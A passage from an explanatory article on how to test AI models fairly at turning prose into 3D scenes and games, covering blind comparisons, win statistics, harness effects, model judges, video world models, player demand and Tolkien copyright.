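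Minecraft became the most popular informal test. One user's Opus 5 version has an endless world with 15 types of terrain and both of Minecraft's main modes, survival and creative. Everyone has the same game to copy, but a list of features isn't much evidence of how well they work. In *AI World Bakeoff*, from July, nine models each built three worlds in three.js. Its creator included some budget models to show how drastic the differences in quality were, and differences that large are the easiest for an informal test to show.

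All the model comparisons that Kobsik describes favour Opus 5, which is some evidence that it is better at this kind of task. But they appeared within days of its release, when people were looking for impressive things to post about it.

### A fairer comparison

A tester with a few hundred dollars could do much better:

1. Fix the passage, wording, harness and budget before the first run, and write the checklist of what the scene must contain.
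2. Run every model the same number of times. Keep all the scenes, including any that won't load.
3. Remove model names from the pages and code, and give the scenes random labels.
4. Pair each scene from one model with a scene from the other. Show each pair in random order and ask judges to choose the better one or call a tie.
5. Have someone who hasn't seen the votes mark each scene against the checklist.

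The website *LLM 3D Worlds Arena* already works partly like this. It shows visitors two worlds made for the same case and hides the models' names until they vote. Anyone who reveals the names first can't cast a ranked vote. Hiding the names stops judges from simply favouring a famous model, though they may still recognize a model by its style.

Some people objected to Karpathy's test because it measures the model and the harness together. The harness can make a large difference. *3DCodeVerse* (2026) compared its own harness with Claude Design, an Anthropic product, on 100 requests for 3D objects. Both used Claude Opus 5.5, yet people preferred 3DCodeVerse's objects in 90% of blind comparisons. A model judge gave those objects 88 points out of 100 and Claude Design's 37. GPT-6 Luna, a much weaker model, scored 86 in the 3DCodeVerse harness. The researchers were testing their own product, which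 uses a scoring guide for a model judge to improve its work, so the human votes are better evidence than the judge's scores.

Using one harness for every model helps, but that harness can still favour one of them. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), the ranking of programming agents reversed when the researchers changed the model. A planned model upgrade also helped one agent more than twice as much as the others. The paper recommends naming the pairing of agent and model that a test covers. Lin and colleagues ran most models in their developers' own harnesses, and used Claude Code for the three that had none. That suits someone deciding which product to use. The shader website's method is a cleaner test of the model alone, because the model gets no tools or error messages.

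### How many wins are enough?

If two models are equally good and there are no ties, each comparison is like tossing a coin. Ten tosses can come out in 1,024 ways, and 176 of those contain at least seven heads:

```
(120 + 45 + 10 + 1) / 1,024 = 17%
```

Winning seven comparisons out of ten is weak evidence that a model is better. The same share of wins means more in a longer test, since a model would win 14 or more out of 20 by chance about 6% of the time. That figure applies if the tester named the expected winner in advance. A tester who would have reported a win for either model should double it.

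| Wins | Chance for one named model | Chance for either model |
|---|---|---|
| 7 of 10 | 17% | 34% |
| 9 of 10 | 1.1% | 2.1% |
| 14 of 20 | 5.8% | 12% |
| 15 of 20 | 2.1% | 4.1% |
| 21 of 30 | 2.1% | 4.3% |

Each comparison needs a new pair of scenes. If ten friends vote on the same two scenes and seven prefer the one by Opus 5, the tester learns something about those scenes but almost nothing about what the models would produce next time. The tester can combine the friends' votes into one verdict per pair. The calculation leaves out ties, but the tester should report how many there were, because many ties suggest that the models are close.

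A short test can also miss a real difference. Suppose one model makes the better scene 70% of the time. In 20 comparisons, it would have only a 42% chance of getting the 15 wins needed to pass the usual 5% threshold. The tester would need roughly 50 comparisons for an 80% chance of detecting that advantage. The 100 scenes would cost $1,000 at Karpathy's price and take 200 hours of running time, though many could run at once.

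Measurements of programming agents give similar numbers. *Identical Runs, Different Results* estimates that detecting one model upgrade takes about 21 runs of each version, and that distinguishing different agents that use the same model takes 39 to 113. Larger differences take far fewer runs to detect. A model that makes the better scene 95% of the time has a 91% chance of winning at least nine of ten comparisons. If Opus 5's advantage with the ballista was as large as it looked, ten more ballistas from each model would probably have confirmed it.

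Those 50 comparisons can use the same passage or 50 different ones, and the coin-toss calculation works for both. Most people choosing a model need to know which is better at turning prose into scenes, and different passages would show that. Repeating Tolkien's sentence would only show which model is better at that sentence.

### What to score

Faithfulness, geometry, motion and style need separate scores because a scene can do well on one and badly on another. A beautiful scene might leave out the heron, for example. The checklist covers faithfulness. A program can measure much of the geometry, such as the gap between a window and its wall. People or a program can check whether things move as they should. Style is a matter of taste, so a blind vote suits it best. Arena voters choose the world that feels "more complete, coherent, and worth exploring", which is a sensible way to compare places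 but doesn't measure whether they match a text.

A model's total score depends on how much weight each task gets, which the total alone doesn't show. In the benchmark by Lin and colleagues, objects and scenes each count for 30% of the total and interactive worlds for 40%. GPT-6.1 Sol comes first overall, although GPT-6 Astra scores higher on interactive worlds, 61.3 to 58.9. If interactive worlds counted for 70%, Astra would narrowly come first.

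Language models can do some of the judging cheaply. *Code4Scene* (2026) tested a model judge on 3D scenes built from text and found that it agreed with individual people's preferences 79% of the time, nearly as often as people agreed with one another (81%). But the researchers had used votes from the same study while developing the judge, so it might do worse on new requests.

Measuring how similar two images are can also work well. *3DCodeBench* found a correlation of 0.964 (1 would be perfect) between people's ranking of 12 models and an automatic measure of image similarity. But those models varied widely in ability, so the result doesn't show that the measure could separate two good ones. The measure also needs a target picture, which Tolkien's paragraph doesn't have.

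Model judges make serious mistakes about movement. Bakshi took a series of pictures of the jungle on each of two islands, with the camera held still. The model judge reported falling rain in both series, although 38.4% of the pixels changed in one and none changed in the other. It also missed a real change in another set of pictures, calling the seasons identical when measurements showed that the colours had shifted. Bakshi therefore gives pixel measurements priority over the judge's reports wherever something can be measured.

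Reading the code doesn't solve the problem, because code can describe things that never appear. Bakshi removed five features from finished worlds but left their code in the files, and a judge that only read code still gave full credit for four of them. An early version of the test searched for keywords, and a one-line file that only named the right objects scored as high as the real worlds. For most items, the final version bases half the credit on the code and half on the pictures. On the five islands, the code and picture scores differed on 32% of the required items, nearly always because the code was there but no picture showed the result.

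Bakshi notes, citing earlier research, that model judges may also prefer work from their own family. In the benchmark by Lin and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra helped write the instructions, judged the pictures and finished second, 1.6 points ahead of Claude Opus 5.5. The researchers hid the models' names from it, and many of the points came from measurements. OpenAI's smaller GPT-6 Luna finished only eighth, so any favouritism can't have been overwhelming. But a slight preference for OpenAI's style could account for the 1.6-point lead. Using a judge from a company with no model in the test would rule out this bias.

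### A clip or two hours of play

Comparing animations takes much longer than comparing drawings. A judge can compare two pelican drawings at a glance, but two two-minute scenes take four minutes to watch, and 50 pairs take more than three hours. The judge also has to remember the first scene while watching the second. Playing them side by side doesn't help much, because the heron may leave at 26 seconds in one scene and 70 in the other. It works better to watch each scene once in full, without sound, and then compare stills of the same event.

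A recording also shows only what its maker chose to film. The shader website is open about this choice. Its clips last ten seconds, and the starting point can vary so that they don't open inside a wall or a wave. Critics of the summer's demos complained that they looked great in short videos but failed when anyone tried to use them. Judging the running scene avoids this problem. Visitors to the arena can circle each world or fly through it, and anyone can do the same with Bag End by running Karpathy's published code.

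METR's March 2026 evaluation went much further. A researcher spent about two hours playing each of the text-only card games that Claude Opus 4.6 had built. Fighting in *Slay the Spire* felt very recognizable, and a screenshot would have looked convincing. But by playing, the researcher found that the map was hard to navigate, some enemies behaved wrongly, and the shop let the player remove a card twice instead of once. In *Balatro*, one voucher turned every card in certain packs into the same card. The researcher still reached the end of both games, with some cheating to speed up the first, and estimated that building either one to that standard by hand would take two to eight weeks.

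This wasn't a benchmark either, since one person judged one version of each game without a strict scoring guide, and the *Balatro* version was a second attempt because the first one's interface was so clumsy. But the researcher discloses this and reports the instructions' main limits, the settings, the token counts and the costs (about $20 and $6), so readers can judge how much weight to give the result. The task also had an advantage over Karpathy's, because almost every card has a right answer in the real games.

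Two hours was not enough. In July the researcher examined *Slay the Spire* more closely and found moderate problems that only long play, close study or an experienced player would reveal. The researcher's impression was that models' work often looks good at first but worse on closer inspection, while first impressions of human work are usually more reliable. If that is right, short clips make models seem better than they are. They could also favor a model whose work only looks good over one that builds things properly.

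### Should a test start with bad results?

Many people who watched Karpathy's scene said it looked bad. Others answered that a new test should start with poor results, as the pelican test did, because that leaves room to show improvement.

A test that leaves room to improve still can't rank models if they all fail or if luck decides which ones succeed. The 11 models tested by Lin and colleagues scored between 42.9 and 66.0 out of 100, a range that leaves plenty of room for improvement and separates the strong models from the weak. In the interactive worlds, activities in which earlier actions affect what the player can do next averaged only 30. Karpathy showed only one model, so nobody knows how much models would differ on his test.

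A test is also easier to judge when failure is obvious and not a matter of taste. One person who discussed the scene suggested asking for a pinball game. Most models include all the right parts but arrange them so that the ball can't leave the launcher or the flippers turn the wrong way. That person said Opus 5 was the first to get it right.

### Karpathy's employer and the missing reruns

Some readers dismissed the post as marketing because Karpathy works for the company that makes Opus 5. Anyone can run the code, so his job matters little to the claim that the model can build such a scene. It is more of a concern given what he left out, including the number of attempts, the exact prompt and any results from other companies' models. An employee may also know which kinds of task suit the model, even if he doesn't mean to exploit that knowledge. To his credit, he was open about the scene's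 faults. A rerun by an outsider who chose the passage would best address the conflict of interest.

There doesn't seem to be a public rerun of Tolkien's paragraph on a later model such as Claude Opus 5.5. The scenes that other people made after Karpathy's post, including the one from *Neuromancer*, weren't comparisons between models. Willison, an outsider, did compare models on a different 3D task. He gave the same prompt for his raccoon game to Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, but each model ran in its own company's harness.

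## Cheap game worlds made on request

Karpathy's most ambitious idea in the post was that people could ask for a world based on any story and spend time in it for entertainment. He thought this would be possible because a model will do work that nobody would do by hand, at a price he called "~free". According to InternetUA, he imagined people entering *The Lord of the Rings* either as full characters or as bystanders.

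### Patience and price

*The Lord of the Rings Online*, a game that opened in 2007, lets players walk around Bag End, and volunteers have been rebuilding Middle-earth in Minecraft since 2010. So the claim that nobody would do this by hand is wrong about Tolkien. It works better for little-known stories, since no studio or fan club is going to build the salt works where Odile Marr hangs up her lantern.

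Since Karpathy's two-hour run, people have reported models working for 8, 12 and 24 hours. But models don't always use the time well. One developer who discussed the post complained that Opus tended to find one bug in a game, fix it and end the session, when a game needs many things adjusted together.

Several readers objected that $10 isn't free, and that nobody would pay it for this scene once the novelty wore off. Whether $10 is cheap depends on the alternative. It buys 12 minutes of work from a programmer who charges $50 an hour, so it's a bargain for someone who needs exactly this scene. Someone choosing how to spend an evening would compare the price with a month of a cheap streaming service.

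Others argued that investors are covering part of the cost, because AI companies may sell tokens for less than they cost to produce. List prices don't show whether this is true. If the true cost were five times the list price, the scene would cost $50, which is still only the cost of an hour of the programmer's time. But few people would spend $50 on a world they meant to throw away, so a large subsidy would weaken Karpathy's forecast about entertainment much more than his point about custom software.

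Prices have been falling, but people may respond by asking for more. Willison quotes Karpathy as saying in June 2026, "I feel my own demand for software growing substantially". Karpathy called this the Jevons paradox, the tendency for total use of something to rise when it becomes cheaper to use. His examples were mostly explainers, dashboards and tools for a single project. They are a weak guide to the demand for games, because games, unlike tools, aren't useful if they're dull.

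### From a scene to a game

A "custom world" can mean several things, and each kind in this table needs everything the one above it needs, and more:

| Kind | What the visitor can do | What the model has to add |
|---|---|---|
| Animated scene | Watch, perhaps from different angles | Objects, lights and a timeline |
| Walkable world | Go anywhere | Controls, solid walls, and detail in places the camera never showed |
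| Playable game | Act, and see the world respond | Rules, goals and a record of what has happened |
| Game people return to | Keep finding reasons to play | Well-judged difficulty, variety and surprises |

Karpathy's run produced an animated scene. Even a viewer who circles the house can't do anything about the party.

A playable game is hard to build because its parts have to work together. ifanr's *为什么新模型发布，都要先做一个游戏？* (2026), a Chinese article about why AI companies show off new models with games, gives the example of a shooter. The enemies, score and levels may each work separately, but the game is unplayable if they don't share the same record of its state. A bullet can also pass through an enemy without the program registering a hit, so the gun lights up but does no damage.

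Entering a story as one of its characters makes the work harder still. In Odile's scene, everything happens in one fixed order. A visitor playing Odile could hang up the wrong lantern, walk past the gate or climb into the boat before the heron leaves. Five independent yes-or-no choices give 2⁵, or 32, versions of the story. Ten give 1,024. Checking one 90-second version with sheets of small frames costs about 7 cents with Opus 5, so looking at every version once would cost this much:

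```
 5 choices:    32 x $0.074 = about $2.40
10 choices: 1,024 x $0.074 = about $75
```

Game designers avoid this growth by leading most choices back to the same plot, or by writing general rules instead of a script. A bystander is much easier to accommodate, since the story can run as written while the visitor wanders through it. What Opus 5 gave Karpathy is fairly close to that half of his forecast, but letting someone play Bilbo would be a much bigger step.

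### What people have built since

That summer, an enthusiast gave Opus 5 a basic instruction and left it for 24 hours to build a 3D game in the style of *Grand Theft Auto VI*. PlayGround.ru's *Нейросеть Claude Opus 5 за 24 часа автономной работы создала прототип игры* (2026) calls the result a prototype. At its usual speed, one copy of Opus 5 could write at most about 4.6 million tokens in a day, which would cost $114, plus the cost of everything it read. 新智元 describes another day-long run that produced an imitation of the *Fallout* games, with a map to explore and characters with branching conversations, in a single 2.3-megabyte file. These runs show that the model can start a game of this kind without help, but they don't show that anyone would want to play it for a week.

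Willison's experience in October is better evidence about enjoyment. In a September talk, he had said that designing a fun game was still a job for people. *Battle Drones* (Willison, 2026) describes how a strategy game changed his mind. He had started the game in July with Claude Fable 5, in the style of *Command & Conquer* (1995). The first version had buildings, units and a computer opponent, but it wasn't fun. In October he told Opus 5.5 to "massively improve" it. The new version had five new maps and much better graphics, but he still got bored quickly.

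Then he typed, "This game isn't fun enough yet. Make it a LOT more fun." Willison (2026) recounts in *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months* that Opus spent 12 hours testing new features and rebalancing the game, which went from boring to deeply entertaining overnight.

This seems to conflict with Karpathy's remark that models can't play games efficiently. An earlier version of *Battle Drones* added a mode in which two computer players fight each other, which may explain the difference. An agent can run these matches and read the results as numbers, without watching the screen. The same method wouldn't work for Karpathy's scene of Bilbo's party, because it has no match results to read.

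*Battle Drones*, however, took more than one request. It went through 12 major versions and 321 saved sets of changes, nearly all made without Willison reading the code. Two people could play each other on phones that exchanged sounds, but the noise caused headaches, so he added online play.

Willison's smallest game is closer to what Karpathy had in mind. On a drive along a tree-lined road, he asked the ordinary Claude chat for a three.js game called *Tree Appreciator*, about noticing the differences between two generated trees. Claude made the game from that one prompt, which told it to "Think hard about how to make sure it is both fun and beautiful." The player turns the trees, looks for three small differences, such as a bird or a squirrel, and collects the finished trees in a herbarium.

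*Emberwick*, a fantasy role-playing game, began as a request for a village where a wall turns transparent when the player walks into a building. The landscape was flat, so he asked for hills, then for tunnels under the village and a cave with a sleeping troll. The fourth game he enjoyed was *Pumpkin Farmer*.

These games show that a model can sometimes reach the third row of the table from a sentence or two. Willison had publicly held the opposite view, which makes his change of mind more convincing. But he was judging his own games, and people often enjoy what they helped make. He found GPT-6 Astra's sense of fun weaker, so the result may also depend on the model. In *Seven Tricks for Making Better Action Games with Claude Opus 5.5*, another developer, abagames, agrees that this model handles nearly every part of game development well, including coming up with ideas, but still recommends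 seven ways to improve the games it makes.

Claude Fable 5.2 followed in November. Tom's Hardware's *Fable 5.2 creates an underwater world in a browser* (2026) describes *Abyssal Garden*, which the web developer Maksymilian Dendura made with a 40-line prompt. It runs at 180 frames a second. Like Karpathy's scene, it is procedural, so it takes up only 96 kilobytes, less than a sixth of a second of video at a typical streaming rate of 5 megabits a second. Dendura took the idea from the demoscene, a community of programmers who compete to get striking visuals out of tiny programs. *Abyssal Garden* is a demo, more like Karpathy's scene than Willison's games.

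*Saltline*, made with the same model, is a playable level of a first-person shooter. The player crosses a cargo port on a rainy night and has to disable three communication relays while avoiding drones and four-legged robots. TMTPost reports that the Anthropic engineer Felix Rieseberg gave Fable 5.2 one prompt and had a result after eight hours, at an estimated cost of $550. That is 55 times Karpathy's figure for one level. *Tree Appreciator* shows that a game can be much simpler, but anyone who wants a short-lived *Grand Theft Auto* probably wants something closer to *Saltline*.

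### Code or video?

Video world models pursue the same goal without scene code, generating each frame as an image in response to the visitor's movements. Google's Genie 3, announced in August 2025, turned a text description into a world that a visitor could explore at 24 frames a second. The world stayed consistent for a few minutes, and the model could retain what had gone out of view for about one minute. Google opened it to some paying subscribers in January 2026, in sessions of up to 60 seconds. By late October, Google had released Genie 4. According to ifanr, the company presents it as a tool for interactive worlds and explorable prototypes.

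| | World written as code | Video world model |
|---|---|---|
| Wait before entering | Minutes to hours | Short |
| Appearance | Often simple, unless the model writes a lot of code | Can look like filmed footage |
| Memory | Every object keeps its coordinates | Objects may change while out of view |
| Rules | Written down, so a programmer can correct them | Learned from video, so hard to correct |
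| Running it | The visitor's own device draws the scene | A powerful computer has to generate every frame |

Kobsik emphasises editing. Anyone can change the code that Opus 5 writes, whereas Genie 3 returns only a stream of images, with nothing to open or reuse. If a window floats in a code world, it floats on every visit until someone corrects its position, and then it stays on the wall. In a video world, the window might float once and never again, and there is no line of code to correct.

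Code is also much cheaper to share than a world made by a video model, which has to generate it again for every visitor. If a thousand people visit a scene that cost $10 to make, that works out to a cent each, because their own computers do the drawing.

On the other hand, video models come closer to Karpathy's phrase "on demand", since nobody has to wait two hours. They also better fit a prediction by Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, that AI would one day generate every pixel. Opus 5 generates a program, and the browser draws the pixels in the ordinary way, although 新智元 credits Opus 5 with fulfilling Huang's prediction.

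Newer video models give visitors more control. In PixVerse's R2, released in September, a visitor can move a character and the camera, and type instructions at any time to add objects or change the surroundings, according to TMTPost. In a story PixVerse made with R2, a creature blocks the way and asks for a gift, and its response depends on whether the visitor offers a dragon or a leaf. This is close to entering a story as a character, though a company's own demonstration doesn't show how often the story stops making sense.

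H3-World, from Tencent and two universities, shows that a company can build such a model by adapting an existing one. The researchers started with an ordinary video model of 33 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training) and used about 8,000 game videos to teach it to follow a player's controls. They adjusted only 0.199% of the parameters, about 66 million. At a show in October, ByteDance turned one spoken or typed sentence into a miniature room. A visitor could fly through it on a paper plane and ask for a spoon to appear beside a cup.

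The two methods can also work together. ByteDance's Seedance 2.5 accepts an untextured 3D model as a guide to where things should be and generates the finished video from it. People who discussed Karpathy's post suggested a similar approach, in which code marks water in one colour and grass in another, and an image model paints over them. For Bag End, the code would keep the windows on the house and Bilbo in the right room, while the video model would add the turf and the candlelight. So far this works best for making films, because a game would need the video model to generate images in real time as the player moves.

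### Do players want them?

Many people who tried the games from that summer complained that they were dull, with basic controls, no original ideas and the same cartoon shading everywhere. One said that after a productive start, every change broke something else. Axios' *The video game industry's new cheat code* (2026) reports that models could really only remake existing games, and that anything original took many expensive rounds of prompting.

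*Battle Drones* partly answers this objection. A prompt made a boring game fun, which some of the critics had called impossible. But it is still a game in the style of *Command & Conquer*, and Willison says the new challenge is finding novel ideas that wouldn't exist without AI. A former game developer in the discussion suggested counting the players who stay for more than 15 minutes. That would be a better measure than the maker's enjoyment. It would also be better than visitor numbers, because many people open such a game only because they are curious about how it was made.

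Another objection to personal worlds, which would remain even with better graphics, is that most people don't have an idea for one and don't want to direct one after a day's work. One sceptic pointed out that image generators are already very good, yet friends hadn't become wildly creative with them. Another person replied that people could start from a template, as readers did with the *Choose Your Own Adventure* books of the 1980s, then change the characters and make choices. That is plausible, but someone else would still do most of the inventing.

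Players also like to talk about the same game, compare how they did and play together. In 2025, more than 100 million people a day were playing games made by other users on Roblox, which suggests a large demand for small, odd worlds, but people visit these worlds with friends. Code worlds would suit this habit well, because the maker can send a link. A group of friends might want a world based on their own running joke even if none of them would enter it alone.

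Players often abandon long games, and some of them might be happier with a short-lived world that offers two good hours. PlayGround.ru reported that fewer than 10% of players had finished the story of *Crimson Desert*, a big-budget game, almost half a year after its release.

According to Axios, the $300 billion games industry has gone through waves of layoffs since a hiring boom during the pandemic, and many studios want to cut costs. Shumer, who invests in AI and so has an interest in the outcome, expects small teams directing agents to make something as big as *Grand Theft Auto VI* one day, perhaps with a studio like Rockstar paying for their tokens. Investors in games also seem to take the threat seriously. When Google opened Genie 3 to subscribers, shares in Unity, which sells a widely used game engine, fell by more than a fifth in a day. However, the fall reflected traders' fears, and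 Genie 3 sessions lasted only a minute.

People who make games are more hostile. In the Game Developers Conference's 2026 survey, 52% of respondents said that generative AI was having a negative effect on the industry, up from 30% a year earlier. Willison describes a "full-blown culture war" among independent developers over AI-assisted programming. Some players object too. Saber Interactive faced a lot of criticism over AI that summer, which extended to its popular game *Space Marine 2*. Such anger could make AI-built games hard to sell, but it matters less for a world that someone makes at home for an evening.

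### Who may build Bag End?

*The Lord of the Rings* is still under copyright. In Britain, copyright lasts for 70 years after the author's death. Tolkien died in 1973, so it expires there at the end of 2043. In the United States, copyright on books of that age lasts for 95 years from publication, so the first volume, published in 1954, is protected until the end of 2049.

The Tolkien Estate manages the rights to the books. Tolkien sold the film and merchandising rights in 1969, and they later passed to Middle-earth Enterprises, which the Swedish games group Embracer bought in 2022. Embracer says that its rights include video games. In 2012 the Estate sued the film company Warner Bros. and the previous owner of these rights over online slot machines and downloadable games, arguing that Tolkien had sold only the right to make physical goods. The parties settled in 2017, so no court decided the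 point. A scene that copies the look of Jackson's Bag End could also infringe the copyright in the films.

American law gives the copyright owner control over adaptations, even unpublished ones, unless the adaptation counts as fair use. Courts consider the purpose of the use, the nature of the original, how much the new work takes and whether it harms the market for the original. Someone who builds a scene from one sentence and watches it at home has a good case on most of these factors. Publishing the scene weakens the case, and selling it weakens it further. A world that lets visitors play through the whole novel would copy its plot and characters and compete with licensed games.

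US law sets maximum damages of $150,000 per work for deliberate infringement. The usual range starts at $750, though an owner can claim actual losses instead. One person who saw Karpathy's post overstated the risk by warning of damages of more than $150,000 for each violation.

The Tolkien Estate has told fans that they may write what they like for private enjoyment, but that it will never authorise them to sell or distribute their work. It enforces this rule. In December 2023, a federal court in California ordered Demetrious Polychron to destroy every copy of an unauthorised sequel he had published. If the Estate applied the same standard to 3D scenes, it would accept someone asking Claude for a hobbit house but object to them posting the code online, as Karpathy did.

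A company that sold such worlds would run a larger risk than its customers, because it would earn money from every adaptation. In June 2025 Disney and Universal sued Midjourney, which sells an image generator, over pictures of the studios' characters that users could request. The company could get licences, but then it could offer only the stories that the owners allowed. Copyright doesn't cover the rules of a game, so a new strategy game like *Battle Drones* is much safer than an adaptation of *The Lord of the Rings*.

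Older books are safer too, though their copyright status can depend on the country. TMTPost mentions a browser game based on *The Little Prince* that an independent creator called Sac made with Opus 5.5 in 16 days. Antoine de Saint-Exupéry died in 1944, so his book is free to use in most of Europe, but a web page is also available in countries where the book is still protected. These include the United States, until the end of 2038, and France, until the early 2030s, because French law gives extra years to authors who died in military service.

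The person who asks for a world may not own it either. The US Copyright Office concluded in January 2025 that prompts alone don't give a person enough control over the result to make them its author. Someone could spend $550 on an original world and have little power to stop others from copying it, unless they wrote or arranged a substantial part of it themselves.
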